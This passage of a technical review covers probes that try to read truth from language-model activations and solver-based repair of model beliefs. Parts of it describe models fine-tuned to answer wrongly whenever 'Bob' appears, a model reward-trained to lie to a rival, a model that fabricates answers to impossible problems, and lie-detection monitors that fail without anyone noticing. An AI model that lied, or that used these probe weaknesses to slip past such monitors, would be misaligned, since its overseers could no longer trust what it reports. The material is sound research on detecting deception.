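| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

Accuracy well below 50% means that the probes often got negated statements backward. This fits the later finding that a probe fitted to statements without "not" can learn whether a statement would be true with any "not" removed. The extra data brought the probes only slightly above chance. But Marks and Tegmark's probes succeeded on negated statements, which suggests that this failure is not general. The choice of layers may partly explain it, since Levinstein and Herrmann used only the last few of LLaMA's 60 layers. A commenter on their work found that the best labeled probe for a newer 70B Llama model was at layer 22 of 80.

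They then ran CCS on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the fourth layer from the end, where the average loss was 0.003, the probe had learned to detect "not". It gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, although only about half of each group was true.

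Normalization should have prevented this shortcut, as it does for "Yes" and "No". But subtracting the averages only stops a linear probe from separating the two groups by their averages, and this probe had a hidden layer of 100 units, which let it use other differences. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter account of the work by Levinstein and Herrmann, adds that linear probes did no better, with accuracy between 53% and 56% despite a loss between 0.002 and 0.004. These probes must have found some other feature unrelated to truth, and as with the first probe, the loss did not reveal the failure.

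### Models that err when Bob is in the prompt

Nothing in these experiments pushed the model itself toward wrong answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, expanded the earlier test by Mallen and Belrose, in which the model's own answer is an unreliable but consistent feature. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models that answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when Bob appears. In addition problems, for example, the models learned to accept Bob's sums only if the first digit was one too high.

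The hardest test used Bob's prompts and the most difficult quarter of the questions. Mallen and colleagues measured how much each probe closed the gap between an average AUC of 0.53, reached by a probe fitted to Bob's answers, and one of 0.87, reached by a labeled probe tested on Alice's hard questions.

| Method | Fitted on Alice's easy questions | Fitted on all questions, including Bob's |
|---|---|---|
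| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA | 54% | 36% |
| Labeled probe on contrast pairs | 75% | not tested |

The first column shows that a probe fitted on easy questions in a trusted context recovered much of the right answer on hard questions in an untrusted one. CCS and PCA probes also rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers, and those that worked well on Alice's questions usually worked on Bob's too.

The main reason to use CCS and PCA is that they need no labels, so they can learn from questions that nobody can answer. But the second column shows that including those questions made both methods much worse. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the methods get no direct benefit from being unsupervised. This is probably because Bob's prompts add other consistent features, such as the answer the model is about to give, which the methods can find instead of truth.

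Prompt wording also had a large effect. On Mistral 7B, PCA fitted on all the questions with many prompt styles mixed together did slightly worse than a probe fitted to Bob's answers. When every prompt ended with the same question about whether the statement was factually correct, PCA closed 67% of the gap. Farquhar and colleagues had earlier found a smaller effect on TruthfulQA, where a preamble about a careful Professor Smith raised accuracy on Chinchilla. They point out that there is no principled way to choose the prompt that brings out a model's own knowledge.

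### Normalizing by cluster

One reply to these failures is to remove the distracting features before looking for truth. *Cluster-norm* does this in three steps:

1. Average the activations of the two halves of each pair. One half is true and the other false, so truth should mostly cancel out, while anything the halves share remains.
2. Group the pairs whose averages are similar. The clustering method chooses the number of groups itself, so nobody has to know what the distractions are.
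3. Subtract the averages for "positive" and "negative" within each group rather than over the whole dataset.

In the example with the added words, each group's averages are either 3 and −3 or 1 and −1. Subtracting each group's averages from its values leaves zero everywhere, so the false contrast disappears. The table shows percent accuracy on movie reviews with Mistral-7B.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalization | Normalization by cluster | Labeled probe |
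|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random word | PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

The method recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases, but it did not reduce the effect of the prompt. On a set of true and false claims that includes common misconceptions, CCS reached 66% accuracy with a plain prompt and 76% with the preamble about Professor Smith, and normalizing by cluster changed either figure by at most one percentage point. The researchers say their method does not separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

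Canavan and colleagues later tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on math problems whose prompts included a professor's opinion of the answer. It did not appreciably improve on ordinary normalization for either CCS or PCA. A method that works on distracting words like "Banana" and "Shed" may therefore fail when the distraction is more closely related to the question.

### Adding a few labels

Another option is to use a few labels. Most tasks have some easy cases that people can label with confidence, and these could help pick out the right feature when several are consistent. Mahbub and colleagues added true survey answers to ICM, which helped in this way for the three countries with the weakest results but made no significant difference for the others. In the quirky models, a labeled probe fitted on Alice's easy questions did better than either unsupervised method.

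Labels help only if truth and the competing feature differ on the labeled examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On the ally's turns, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those turns could learn either.

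Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. At the last layer, a probe fitted on the ally's turns had an AUC of 0.006 on the rival's turns, so it ranked the answers almost perfectly backward. A probe fitted on both kinds of turn reached 1.000. The second result suggests that the model still represented the truth, although the first alone could be taken to mean that it had stopped. This evidence is limited because the second probe had about twice as much data, and because the bit was written in the prompt, so the probe may have been reading a copy of it.

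Even the first probe reached an AUC of 1.000 on the rival's turns at some earlier layers. Mallen and colleagues also found that probes on later layers sometimes copied the model's output. Reading an earlier layer reduces this problem, but the labeled examples can't be used to choose a safe layer, because the model's answer is true in all of them.

### Harder tests of current methods

Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in February 2026. They argue that standard benchmarks are too easy because truth is usually their most salient feature, correct and incorrect claims are balanced, and every claim has a definite answer. They built datasets without these advantages. Each method could use unlabeled examples of the task and labels for the much easier task of judging whether one number is larger than another.

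They compared direct questions, prompts with randomly labeled examples, bootstrapped labeling, CCS, PCA and a probe fitted on the easy labels. They also tried two new ideas:

- The first fits one probe to minimize a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard task and the ordinary labeled loss on the easy one. The hope is that the hard task supplies the relevant features and the easy labels exclude the wrong ones.
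- The second is an ensemble, which combines 128 or 256 probes with random directions, or as many principal components. In one version, each new probe joins with a weight of 1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on most examples, and −1 otherwise. In another, probes that do well on the easy labels get more weight. A probe with an AUC of 0.9 on the easy task counts about 55 times as much as one at chance.

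#### Features that stand out more than truth

The math test gave Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. When the researchers added a line in which a professor gives one of the two answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and putting one solution in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2.

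Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more damage because it is more salient to the model. They have no separate measure of salience, so this explanation comes close to restating the result. Two other datasets support it better, because each contains two features and the prompt makes clear which one the model should judge.

| Dataset | When the prompt asks for one feature | When it asks for the other |
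|---|---|---|
| LIAR, statements checked by PolitiFact | Asked for political leaning, all methods follow political leaning | Asked for factual correctness, all except ensembles of PCA components still follow political leaning more |
| Civil Comments, comments from news sites | Asked for toxicity, methods generally follow toxicity | Asked for sexual explicitness, all except bootstrapped labeling follow toxicity about as much or more |

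The asymmetry makes these results informative. If the methods had ignored the prompt at random, they would not have picked the same feature both times. The exceptions also differ between datasets. Canavan and colleagues note that the ensemble of PCA components avoided political leaning on LIAR but did not avoid the competing feature on Civil Comments. Someone without labels could not know which method to trust on a new dataset.

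#### Training sets with only one kind of answer

People often want to detect rare events, in which case most of their unlabeled examples will be ordinary. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in a set of math problems from 0% to 100%. Compared with a balanced set, CCS and PCA did much worse with only correct solutions, but as well or better with only incorrect ones.

The second result surprised the researchers. If every solution is wrong, truth changes together with the answer word, so subtracting the averages should remove both. Perhaps a difference in plausibility survives the subtraction because some solutions are more obviously wrong than others, but this doesn't explain why the two cases differ, since correct solutions also vary in how obviously right they are.

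In the other test, models had to distinguish malicious sequences of ten computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, only the probe fitted on the easy number comparisons scored above an AUC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70B Llama model. The balance of the hard task's data can't affect this probe because it never trains on that data. With the 8B model it scored only 0.67, lower than CCS scored on balanced data. Most unsupervised methods were already weak on balanced data, partly because of salient features such as length.

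#### Confidence about questions with no factual answer

The last test used the mixture of math solutions and political claims on which bootstrapped labeling had accepted all the liberal answers. A good method should be confident about the math and stay near the middle on the politics. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues compared how widely the scores spread. If G is the set of scores on math and P the set on politics, with means μ_G and μ_P, then

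relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

If the math and political scores have equal means and variances of 9 and 1, the result is 4.5/5 = 90%. If their variances are also equal, the result is 50%. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that ranked the math solutions with an AUC above 0.8.

The measure combines two failures. Some methods, including bootstrapped labeling, gave political claims scores as extreme as those for math. CCS separated the math from the politics, which increases the last term of the formula. Canavan and colleagues concede that mixing math and political claims is unrealistic and makes this mistake easier to make. But overconfidence on the political claims is a problem in its own right, because a user would have no sign that these verdicts reflect opinion.

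### Would richer logic help?

Canavan and colleagues found that ensembles and combinations of hard and easy data sometimes improved results, but no method was reliable on all three challenges. They did not test methods that fine-tune the model, or consistency conditions richer than those of CCS and bootstrapping.

Checking conjunctions and entailments would exclude some of the false features. A probe that reads random words attached to "A", "B" and "A and B" would break the rule for conjunctions about half the time, so a method that checked the rule could reject it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that richer conditions could remove crude distractions such as "Banana" and "Shed", but they expect the simulated beliefs of other people to remain. A person's beliefs also follow the rules of negation, conjunction and entailment, at least roughly.

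Collin Burns had suggested that researchers could list these few features and identify the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Features that represent superstitions and the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would all help a model predict text from the internet. It is still unclear how many of these features are consistent enough to pass a demanding set of logical checks, because real people contradict themselves and a model's representations of them may be inconsistent too.

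The researchers found all the failures described here because they had labels for the test questions. Canavan and colleagues warn that in actual use, the same failures could go unnoticed. Suppose a company uses an unsupervised method to check whether an AI system is breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. Nobody could check the method's answers in those cases, and good results on math benchmarks would be little evidence that they were correct. The company might discover that the method had picked out the wrong feature only after serious harm.

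## Belief stores repaired by a constraint solver

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) checks a model's answers against thousands of implications and exclusions, whereas contrast-consistent search uses only negation and internal coherence maximization adds a rule or two for each dataset. The system stores every answer from a question-answering model in a memory, uses a constraint solver to change answers that conflict with the rest, and puts stored answers into later prompts. The model's weights stay fixed, unlike in later methods that train a model on its repaired beliefs.

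### Turning beliefs into a MaxSAT problem

BeliefBank receives a stream of yes/no questions and records each answer as a belief. A belief consists of a sentence, a true/false label, and a weight between 0 and 1, which is the model's confidence in the answer. If the model answers with 0.9 confidence that a poodle is a dog, the system stores ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9).

Constraints have weights too. The constraint "if X is a dog, X has a tail" might have a weight of 0.8, and the system applies it to every entity by substituting the entity for X. An exclusion, such as that nothing is both a bird and a fish, takes two constraints: "if X is a bird, X is not a fish" and "if X is a fish, X is not a bird."

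The system has to remove contradictions while keeping most of the model's answers, since they are its source of facts. Kassner and colleagues therefore treat each answer as one more constraint, with a penalty for overriding it. They then solve a weighted MaxSAT problem with Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, which assigns true or false to each claim so that the total weight of the broken constraints is as small as possible. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) describes a successor that gets its constraints from the model itself and uses the same encoding with a dedicated MaxSAT solver.

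A MaxSAT solver takes each constraint as a clause, a list of claims or negated claims joined by "or". A belief is a clause with only one claim. The implication "if a poodle is a dog, then a poodle has a tail" becomes "a poodle is not a dog, or a poodle has a tail". This clause is false only if a poodle is a dog without a tail.

The model produces the confidences and the researchers set the constraint weights, so a 0.9 may not mean the same thing in both. To put them on a common scale, the system multiplies the confidences by a number λ. Kassner and colleagues chose λ using labeled facts that they kept out of the main test. A small λ makes it easier for the solver to override the model's answers.

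### When the cheapest repair is the right one

Suppose a model's belief that a poodle is a dog has a weight of 0.9, and its belief that a poodle does not have a tail has a weight of 0.4. The constraint that dogs have tails has a weight of 0.8, and λ is 1. The table gives the penalty for each possible assignment, first with these weights and then with two changes to them.

| Dog | Tail | What it breaks | Tail belief 0.4, constraint 0.8 | Tail belief 0.95, constraint 0.8 | Tail belief 0.95, constraint 2 |
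|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | the tail belief | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| true | false | the constraint | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 |
| false | false | the dog belief | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| false | true | both beliefs | 1.3 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

With the original weights, the option with the lowest penalty is to change the tail belief, which has a penalty of 0.4 and makes both answers correct. If the model is 0.95 confident that a poodle has no tail, any repair has a higher penalty than the 0.8 for leaving the contradiction in place, so the solver changes nothing and the false belief remains.

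A heavier constraint removes the contradiction but makes the beliefs less accurate. When the constraint's weight is 2, the solver gets the lowest penalty, 0.9, by giving up the belief that a poodle is a dog. The store then holds that a poodle is not a dog and has no tail, which is consistent, but both beliefs are false. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.4 would have the same effect as raising the constraint's weight from 0.8 to 2, because only the ratio of the weight to λ matters.

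When two beliefs clash and no other beliefs or constraints affect them, the solver corrects the false one only if it weighs less than both the true one and the constraint. Other beliefs can change the outcome. Suppose the model also believes, with a weight of 0.9, that a poodle barks, and a rule with a weight of 2 says that anything that barks is a dog. Giving up the dog belief now means giving up the barking belief too, for a total weight of 1.8. Changing the tail belief means giving up only 0.95, so the solver corrects it, even though the model was most confident in that belief.

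In one BeliefBank repair, the model had accepted that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, which an exclusion rule forbids. The solver rejected "vertebrate" because denying that a pine is a plant would have clashed with other beliefs, such as that a pine is a tree.

But weak rules can also add up to a mistake. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. It also answered that rats have tails and catch mice, and several rules linked such properties to being a cat. Together, these rules outweighed a strong constraint against rats being felines, so the solver changed the answer to "a rat is a cat". Ten weak rules count as much as one strong one, even if they all reflect the same superficial resemblance.

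### The original experiments

Kassner and colleagues took implications about 121 general concepts, such as "mammal", from ConceptNet, a public collection of everyday facts, and filtered them by hand, which left 1,836. They added 388 exclusions, assuming that neighboring categories in a taxonomy do not overlap. Each exclusion counts as two rules, so there were 2,612 constraints in total.

They also added weaker rules that run backward, from a property to the things that have it. For example, something with a tail must be a dog, a cat or another of the listed animals. These rules were meant to discourage the solver from marking every claim false, which would break none of the other constraints because each applies only when some claim is true. With the backward rules, the solver is penalized if it marks "it has a tail" true and every listed animal false.

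Kassner and colleagues tested Macaw, the model that gave contradictory answers about magpies, on 12,525 simple claims about 85 animals and plants. They set the constraint weights using 1,072 labeled facts about seven entities, then asked the test questions in ten batches.

In some runs, the system put three stored beliefs about the same entity into the prompt before each question. This feedback can change an answer. Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but answered that they don't when the prompt included "Swallows are not fish". The researchers compared random beliefs with relevant ones, those that would conflict most strongly with a yes or a no. For "Is a poodle an animal?", the beliefs that a poodle is a dog and a mammal are relevant because a no would contradict both.

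The table gives the results after all ten batches. Consistency is the percentage of applicable constraints that the store satisfies, where a constraint applies if the store accepts its condition. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, with recall, the share of true claims that the system accepts.

| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
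| Feedback with random beliefs about the entity | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Feedback with relevant beliefs | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Constraint solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and relevant feedback | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver accounts for most of the improvement. Relevant feedback raised F1 by about ten points when used alone, but by less than one point when added to the solver.

Accuracy and consistency did not always improve together. Feedback with random beliefs raised F1 by 8.5 points and left consistency unchanged. After the first batch, the solver had brought consistency to 98.2%, but F1 was only 72.3. By the last batch, consistency had fallen to 96.0% and F1 had risen to 85.8. A small store has few related claims, so it is easy to make consistent but gives the solver little information for finding mistakes.

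Feedback depends on the order of the questions, since an early mistake can spread. When the prompt included the false belief "A poodle is not a mammal", Macaw stopped accepting that a poodle is a dog. Correct beliefs can also spread. In a brief test, after the first batch, a person corrected every wrong belief in the store, about six on average, and the system then continued with the solver. Excluding the corrected beliefs, the final F1 and consistency were each two points higher. In another run, the researchers collected all of Macaw's unrepaired answers, then asked every question again with relevant feedback from them. F1 reached only 74.5, even though each question could draw on the answers to all the others. Kassner and colleagues conclude that feedback works better when the store improves along the way.

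The test favored the solver, which enforced many of the same rules that had produced the answer key. People labeled only the claims that did not follow from others, and the researchers inferred the remaining labels from the implications and exclusions. If a rule had an exception, the inferred label and the solver's repair could contain the same error.

Exclusion rules were also well suited to Macaw's mistakes, because it accepted too many claims and the rules require rejecting some of them. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true claims, but only about 54% of the claims it accepted were true. For example, it accepted that a poodle is a bathroom. In the work on internal coherence maximization, enforcing consistency on pairs of opposite claims seemed to help for a similar reason. A model that wrongly rejects as many claims as it wrongly accepts might gain less.

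### Checking each answer against the earlier ones

Recent work applies the idea to large language models that answer several questions about the same situation. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026), models answered questions about 390 sets of premises, with about five questions in each bundle. For each claim, the model had to decide whether the premises entail it, contradict it or leave it unknown. The system then does the following:

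1. It has the model translate its answer into a logical commitment. "Entailed" commits the model to the claim, "contradicted" to its negation, and "unknown" to nothing.
2. A solver checks whether the premises and all the commitments so far are satisfiable, meaning that they can all be true together.
3. If they are not, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a group of commitments that cannot all be true given the premises.
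4. The model sees the core and proposes a revision. After two failed attempts, the system drops the new commitment and changes the answer to "unknown".

For example, a model might accept that two meetings can overlap and later that the bookings stay within the room's capacity, although the overlap would exceed it. The solver finds the contradiction and repairs it by changing the answer about the overlap.

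Unlike BeliefBank, this system has no confidence weights. It treats the premises as certain and chooses the repair that withdraws the fewest earlier commitments. This keeps the conversation stable but favors an early mistake over a later correct answer that contradicts it.

#### Finding the core

An unsatisfiable core is minimal if removing any one of its members resolves the clash. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, finds one by removing each constraint in turn and checking whether the rest still clash. If they do, the constraint stays out; otherwise it goes back in. This takes at most one check per constraint.

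Suppose the premises are that every poodle is a dog and no dog is a cat, and a model has asserted "Rex is a poodle", "Rex has a tail" and "Rex is a cat". Removing "Rex has a tail" leaves the contradiction in place, so that claim stays out. Removing either of the other two resolves the contradiction, so both go back in and form the core. At least one of them must be false if the premises are true, but the core doesn't identify which.

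A core can still help the model that has to make the repair. Sarkar had models translate scheduling and seating problems, some of which had no solution, into formal constraints. When a weaker model was told only that the solver had found no solution, it often kept editing the constraints until the solver found one, and it made up solutions to 79% of the impossible problems. When it was given a minimal core, it made up solutions to 7%. The test included only 14 impossible problems, and a stronger model made up no solutions with either kind of feedback. The stronger model also did better without the solver, solving 98.7% of all the problems by reasoning step by step and 89.6% with the solver and cores.

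#### Measurements across related questions

The table gives Salla and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model. A bundle is satisfiable if all its answers are compatible with one another and with the premises.

| Method | Accuracy | Satisfiable bundles | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
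| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Checking and repairing removed most contradictions but raised accuracy by only five points. The majority vote was one point more accurate than checking and repairing, although more than a third of its bundles were contradictory. This pattern held for all five models compared, so consistency across a conversation is a poor guide to which method gives the most correct answers.

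The check alone raised the share of satisfiable bundles from 52% to 84%, averaged over the five models. Asking the model to revise its answer without showing it the core brought the share to 88%, and showing it the core brought the share to 91%.

The satisfiability check misses any mistake that is compatible with the premises. If we know only that Rex is a dog, "entailed" is the wrong answer to "Is Rex a poodle?", but it doesn't contradict the premises. Answering "unknown" to everything would also pass every check. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers changed by no more than about one percentage point, and conclude that the gains did not come from abstaining. That small change is hard to reconcile with the check-only version, which replaces clashing answers with "unknown". In one test, this version made another 30% of DeepSeek-R1's bundles satisfiable. With about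 five questions per bundle, that should have raised the share of "unknown" answers by around six points.

Salla and colleagues compare their method only with ways of prompting the model, so the results don't show whether repairing the model's answers is better than replacing them with the solver's. Once the premises are in logical form, a solver can answer the questions itself, because a claim follows from the premises if they can't all be true together with its negation. Either approach depends on an accurate translation into logic. In a manual check, the model translated its answers correctly in 91–95% of cases, depending on the type of problem.

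#### A consistent store and an inconsistent answer

In BeliefBank, the solver's result replaces the stored answer. When a model instead writes a new answer with the store as context, it may ignore what the store contains. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) measured how often this happens. Users added requirements to a puzzle, schedule or seating plan over four to ten turns. The system kept a list of the requirements and checked both the list and the model's latest plan. When it found a problem, it asked the model for a revision, and if the list contradicted itself, the request included a minimal set of conflicting requirements.

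In all four models tested, this improved accuracy by 1.8 to 15 points over the best other method. In 98–100% of the remaining errors, the list was consistent but the plan violated it, so a system that checks only its store for contradictions would miss nearly all of them. Telling the model about such a violation often did not help. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, gave a correct plan after only 4% of these warnings, and gpt-oss-20b after 33%.

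### The cost of a growing store

A large store has too many truth assignments for a solver to try them all. Exact MaxSAT solvers avoid most of the search, often by finding unsatisfiable cores that rule out many assignments at once, but hard problems can still take too long. In *An Efficient Core-Guided Solver for Weighted Partial MaxSAT*, Pan, Wang and Cai (2025) tested solvers on 571 problems from a 2024 competition, with a one-hour limit for each. The best solver that did not rely on other solvers finished 438 of them, in an average of 157 seconds. The problems came from fields such as circuit design and bioinformatics, so these results show that exact solving can be too slow but don't establish how long a typical belief store would take.

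BeliefBank's problems are easier because each constraint concerns a single entity. Its 12,525 claims split into 85 separate problems of about 147 claims each, and doubling the number of entities only doubles the work. But many useful constraints connect different entities. Kassner and colleagues give the example of a system that output the claims that oxygen is colorless, that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green. Catching this error requires a rule that links claims about plants to claims about oxygen. Enough such rules would merge the separate problems into one large problem.

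The number of constraints also grows quickly. Applying 2,612 rules to 85 entities can produce about 222,000 specific constraints, even without the backward rules. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of large knowledge bases, describes fast solvers built for huge numbers of short clauses like these. They guarantee only that the clauses they satisfy have at least half the total weight of those satisfied in the best solution. A repair far short of the best one could leave many contradictions in place or override answers it should have kept.

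Checking satisfiability after each answer takes less computation than solving the MaxSAT problem again, since the solver can reuse earlier work and doesn't have to find the best compromise. In tests by Salla and colleagues, checking took about one solver call per question. The solver had 30 seconds for each check, and the system answered "unknown" if time ran out. The tests used only about five questions per bundle, so they show little about a store that grows over months. The researchers leave longer bundles to future work.

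The model can lose the ability to use the store effectively before the solver becomes too slow. BeliefBank put only three beliefs into each prompt. When Kawada included the whole list of requirements, up to 3,000 tokens, without any repair, accuracy fell by two to three points for two of the four models. Even with checks and repairs, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 93% on the first turn to 40% on the tenth.

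Someone or something must also record how the claims in a large store are related. *PACMI* (October 2026) describes a memory for AI agents that tracks which stored statements depend on which others, so that it can withdraw a conclusion when the statements supporting it no longer hold. But in its tests, these dependencies came from annotations supplied with the data.

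## Where the constraints come from when nobody writes them

Kassner and colleagues gathered BeliefBank's constraints largely by hand, and a system that answers arbitrary questions would need a new list for every subject. Three systems from 2022 and 2023 got their constraints from language models instead. All three pass their beliefs and constraints to the same weighted MaxSAT solver, RC2, so they differ mainly in how they obtain the constraints. The language models they used are weak by 2026 standards.

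### Comparing answers in pairs

Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, took the constraints from a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. Their system, ConCoRD, works as follows:

1. A question-answering model proposes one or more answers to each question, with probabilities.
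2. A small converter turns each question and answer into a statement. "Is it true that a poodle is a river?" and "No" become "A poodle is not a river."
3. The NLI model reads the statements in pairs and gives the most likely relation between them, with a probability.
4. The solver picks one answer per question.

The solver searches for the combination of answers with the highest score. Choosing an answer with probability p multiplies the score by p/(1 − p), and breaking a relation with probability r multiplies it by 1 − r. In one of the paper's examples, a model's most likely answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. Suppose the model gives Tbilisi 0.8 and Atlanta 0.2 for Georgia, and Tbilisi 0.6 and Kabul 0.4 for Afghanistan. The NLI model gives a 90% probability that Tbilisi can't be the capital of both.

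| Afghanistan | Georgia | From the answers | From the relation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 2.67 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Tbilisi | Atlanta | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Kabul | Atlanta | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |

ConCoRD chooses the second row, where both answers are right. It also has a setting, β, that controls how much weight the answers get relative to the relations. The answer factors are raised to the power β and the relation factors to the power 1 − β. In this example, ConCoRD keeps the contradictory answers if β is above about 0.74.

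Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on the BeliefBank questions with two sizes of Macaw. They measured consistency against the hand-gathered constraints, which ConCoRD did not use.

| Model | Source of constraints | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | none | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| Macaw-Large | NLI model | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| Macaw-Large | gathered by hand | 86.2 | 93.4 |
| Macaw-3B | none | 85.5 | 87.1 |
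| Macaw-3B | NLI model | 93.1 | 94.7 |
| Macaw-3B | gathered by hand | 90.5 | 93.6 |

Accuracy and consistency rose by similar amounts here. Surprisingly, the NLI model's constraints gave more accurate answers than the hand-gathered ones, which Kassner and colleagues had used to produce much of the answer key. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting relations and filtering out the doubtful ones may work better than rigidly applying a fixed list. The NLI model may also have found relations missing from the list.

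The gains were smaller on questions about images, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?" Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6% for one model and from 78.4% to 80.4% for another. The paper's consistency measure for this task rose by five to six points, but it counts groups of questions in which every answer is right, so it partly measures accuracy.

### Reasons for and reasons against

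ConCoRD can only compare existing answers. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck et al., 2022) has GPT-3 generate further claims by arguing both sides of a question. For "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars", the model continues both "True, because" and "False, because". One reason it gave for "false" was that Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek. The model then argues for and against each reason in the same way, which produces a tree of claims.

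A branch stops growing when it reaches a reason that the model accepts while rejecting its negation, or the reverse. The method removes any branch that reaches the maximum depth of two without finding such a reason. GPT-3 often judged a statement and its negation to be both true or both false, so this test removes many reasons that give little evidence of what the model takes to be true.

The solver needs two kinds of weights. The first measures how firmly the model accepts a reason E:

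w = [p(true | E) − p(true | not E)] / [p(true | E) + p(true | not E)]

If the model calls E true with probability 0.9 and its negation true with probability 0.3, the weight is 0.5. The second weight measures how strongly E supports one verdict. It is the probability of generating E after that verdict, divided by the sum of E's probabilities after each of the two verdicts. If the model is equally likely to generate E after either verdict, this weight is 0.5.

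Suppose the Star Trek reason has a belief weight of 0.5 and a link to "false" of 0.8. An opposing reason, that Kirk travels between the stars, has a belief weight of 0.3 and a link to "true" of 0.6. To accept the original claim, the solver must drop the Star Trek reason or its link, for a penalty of at least 0.5. It can reject the claim by dropping the opposing reason, for a penalty of only 0.3, so it does that.

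The main experiments replaced the second kind of weight with relations found by a separate NLI model, which compared all pairs of claims in the tree. Each relation it found got a weight of 1. These constraints worked better than those from GPT-3's own probabilities, raising accuracy on Com2Sense, a set of commonsense claims, from 65.6% to 72.5%. The NLI model had scored 90.2% on a standard NLI benchmark. The table compares the full method with others that used the same version of GPT-3.

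| Method | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 |
| Majority vote over 20 reasoned answers | 61.4 | 60.8 | 70.5 |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5 | 69.5 | 85.2 |

Jung and colleagues do not report how many constraints the final answers satisfy, but Com2Sense gives an indirect measure of consistency. Its test set pairs each claim with a similar one that has the opposite truth value, so a model that gets only one of the two right has given both the same truth value. Maieutic prompting got 75.0% of the claims right and 68.7% of the pairs entirely right, while a fine-tuned version of UnifiedQA got 71.3% of the claims and 51.3% of the pairs. These figures imply that maieutic prompting got only one claim right in 12.6% of pairs and neither right in 18.7%, compared with 40.0% and 8.7% for UnifiedQA.

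| Result for a pair | Maieutic prompting | UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 69% | 51% |
| One right, one wrong | 13% | 40% |
| Both wrong | 19% | 9% |

Each pair contains one true claim and one false claim. A method that gets only one of them right has given both the same verdict, which is inconsistent, while a method that gets both wrong is still consistent. Compared with UnifiedQA, maieutic prompting was inconsistent on far fewer pairs but got both claims wrong on about twice as many.

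### A graph of beliefs and rules

REFLEX, the system in *Language Models with Rationality* (2023), also has a model generate reasons, but its rules can have several premises. For each multiple-choice question, it builds one graph that covers all the options:

1. It turns each option into a claim, such as "giraffes give live birth".
2. The model generates statements that together would entail the claim, here "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal".
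3. The model judges whether each statement is true and whether the statements really entail the claim. Its confidence in each judgment becomes a weight.
4. The system adds the negation of every claim, with a rule that exactly one of the two is true, and looks for reasons behind the reasons, up to five levels deep.
5. It requires at least one option to be true and penalizes accepting more than one.

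The average graph has more than 350 statements. Building one takes from about ten seconds to several minutes, and the solver then repairs it in less than a millisecond. REFLEX then discards any rule that the repaired beliefs still break, leaving a consistent explanation of the answer.

The underlying model was Entailer, which has 11 billion parameters. Consistency has the same meaning as in the BeliefBank tests.

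| Dataset | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

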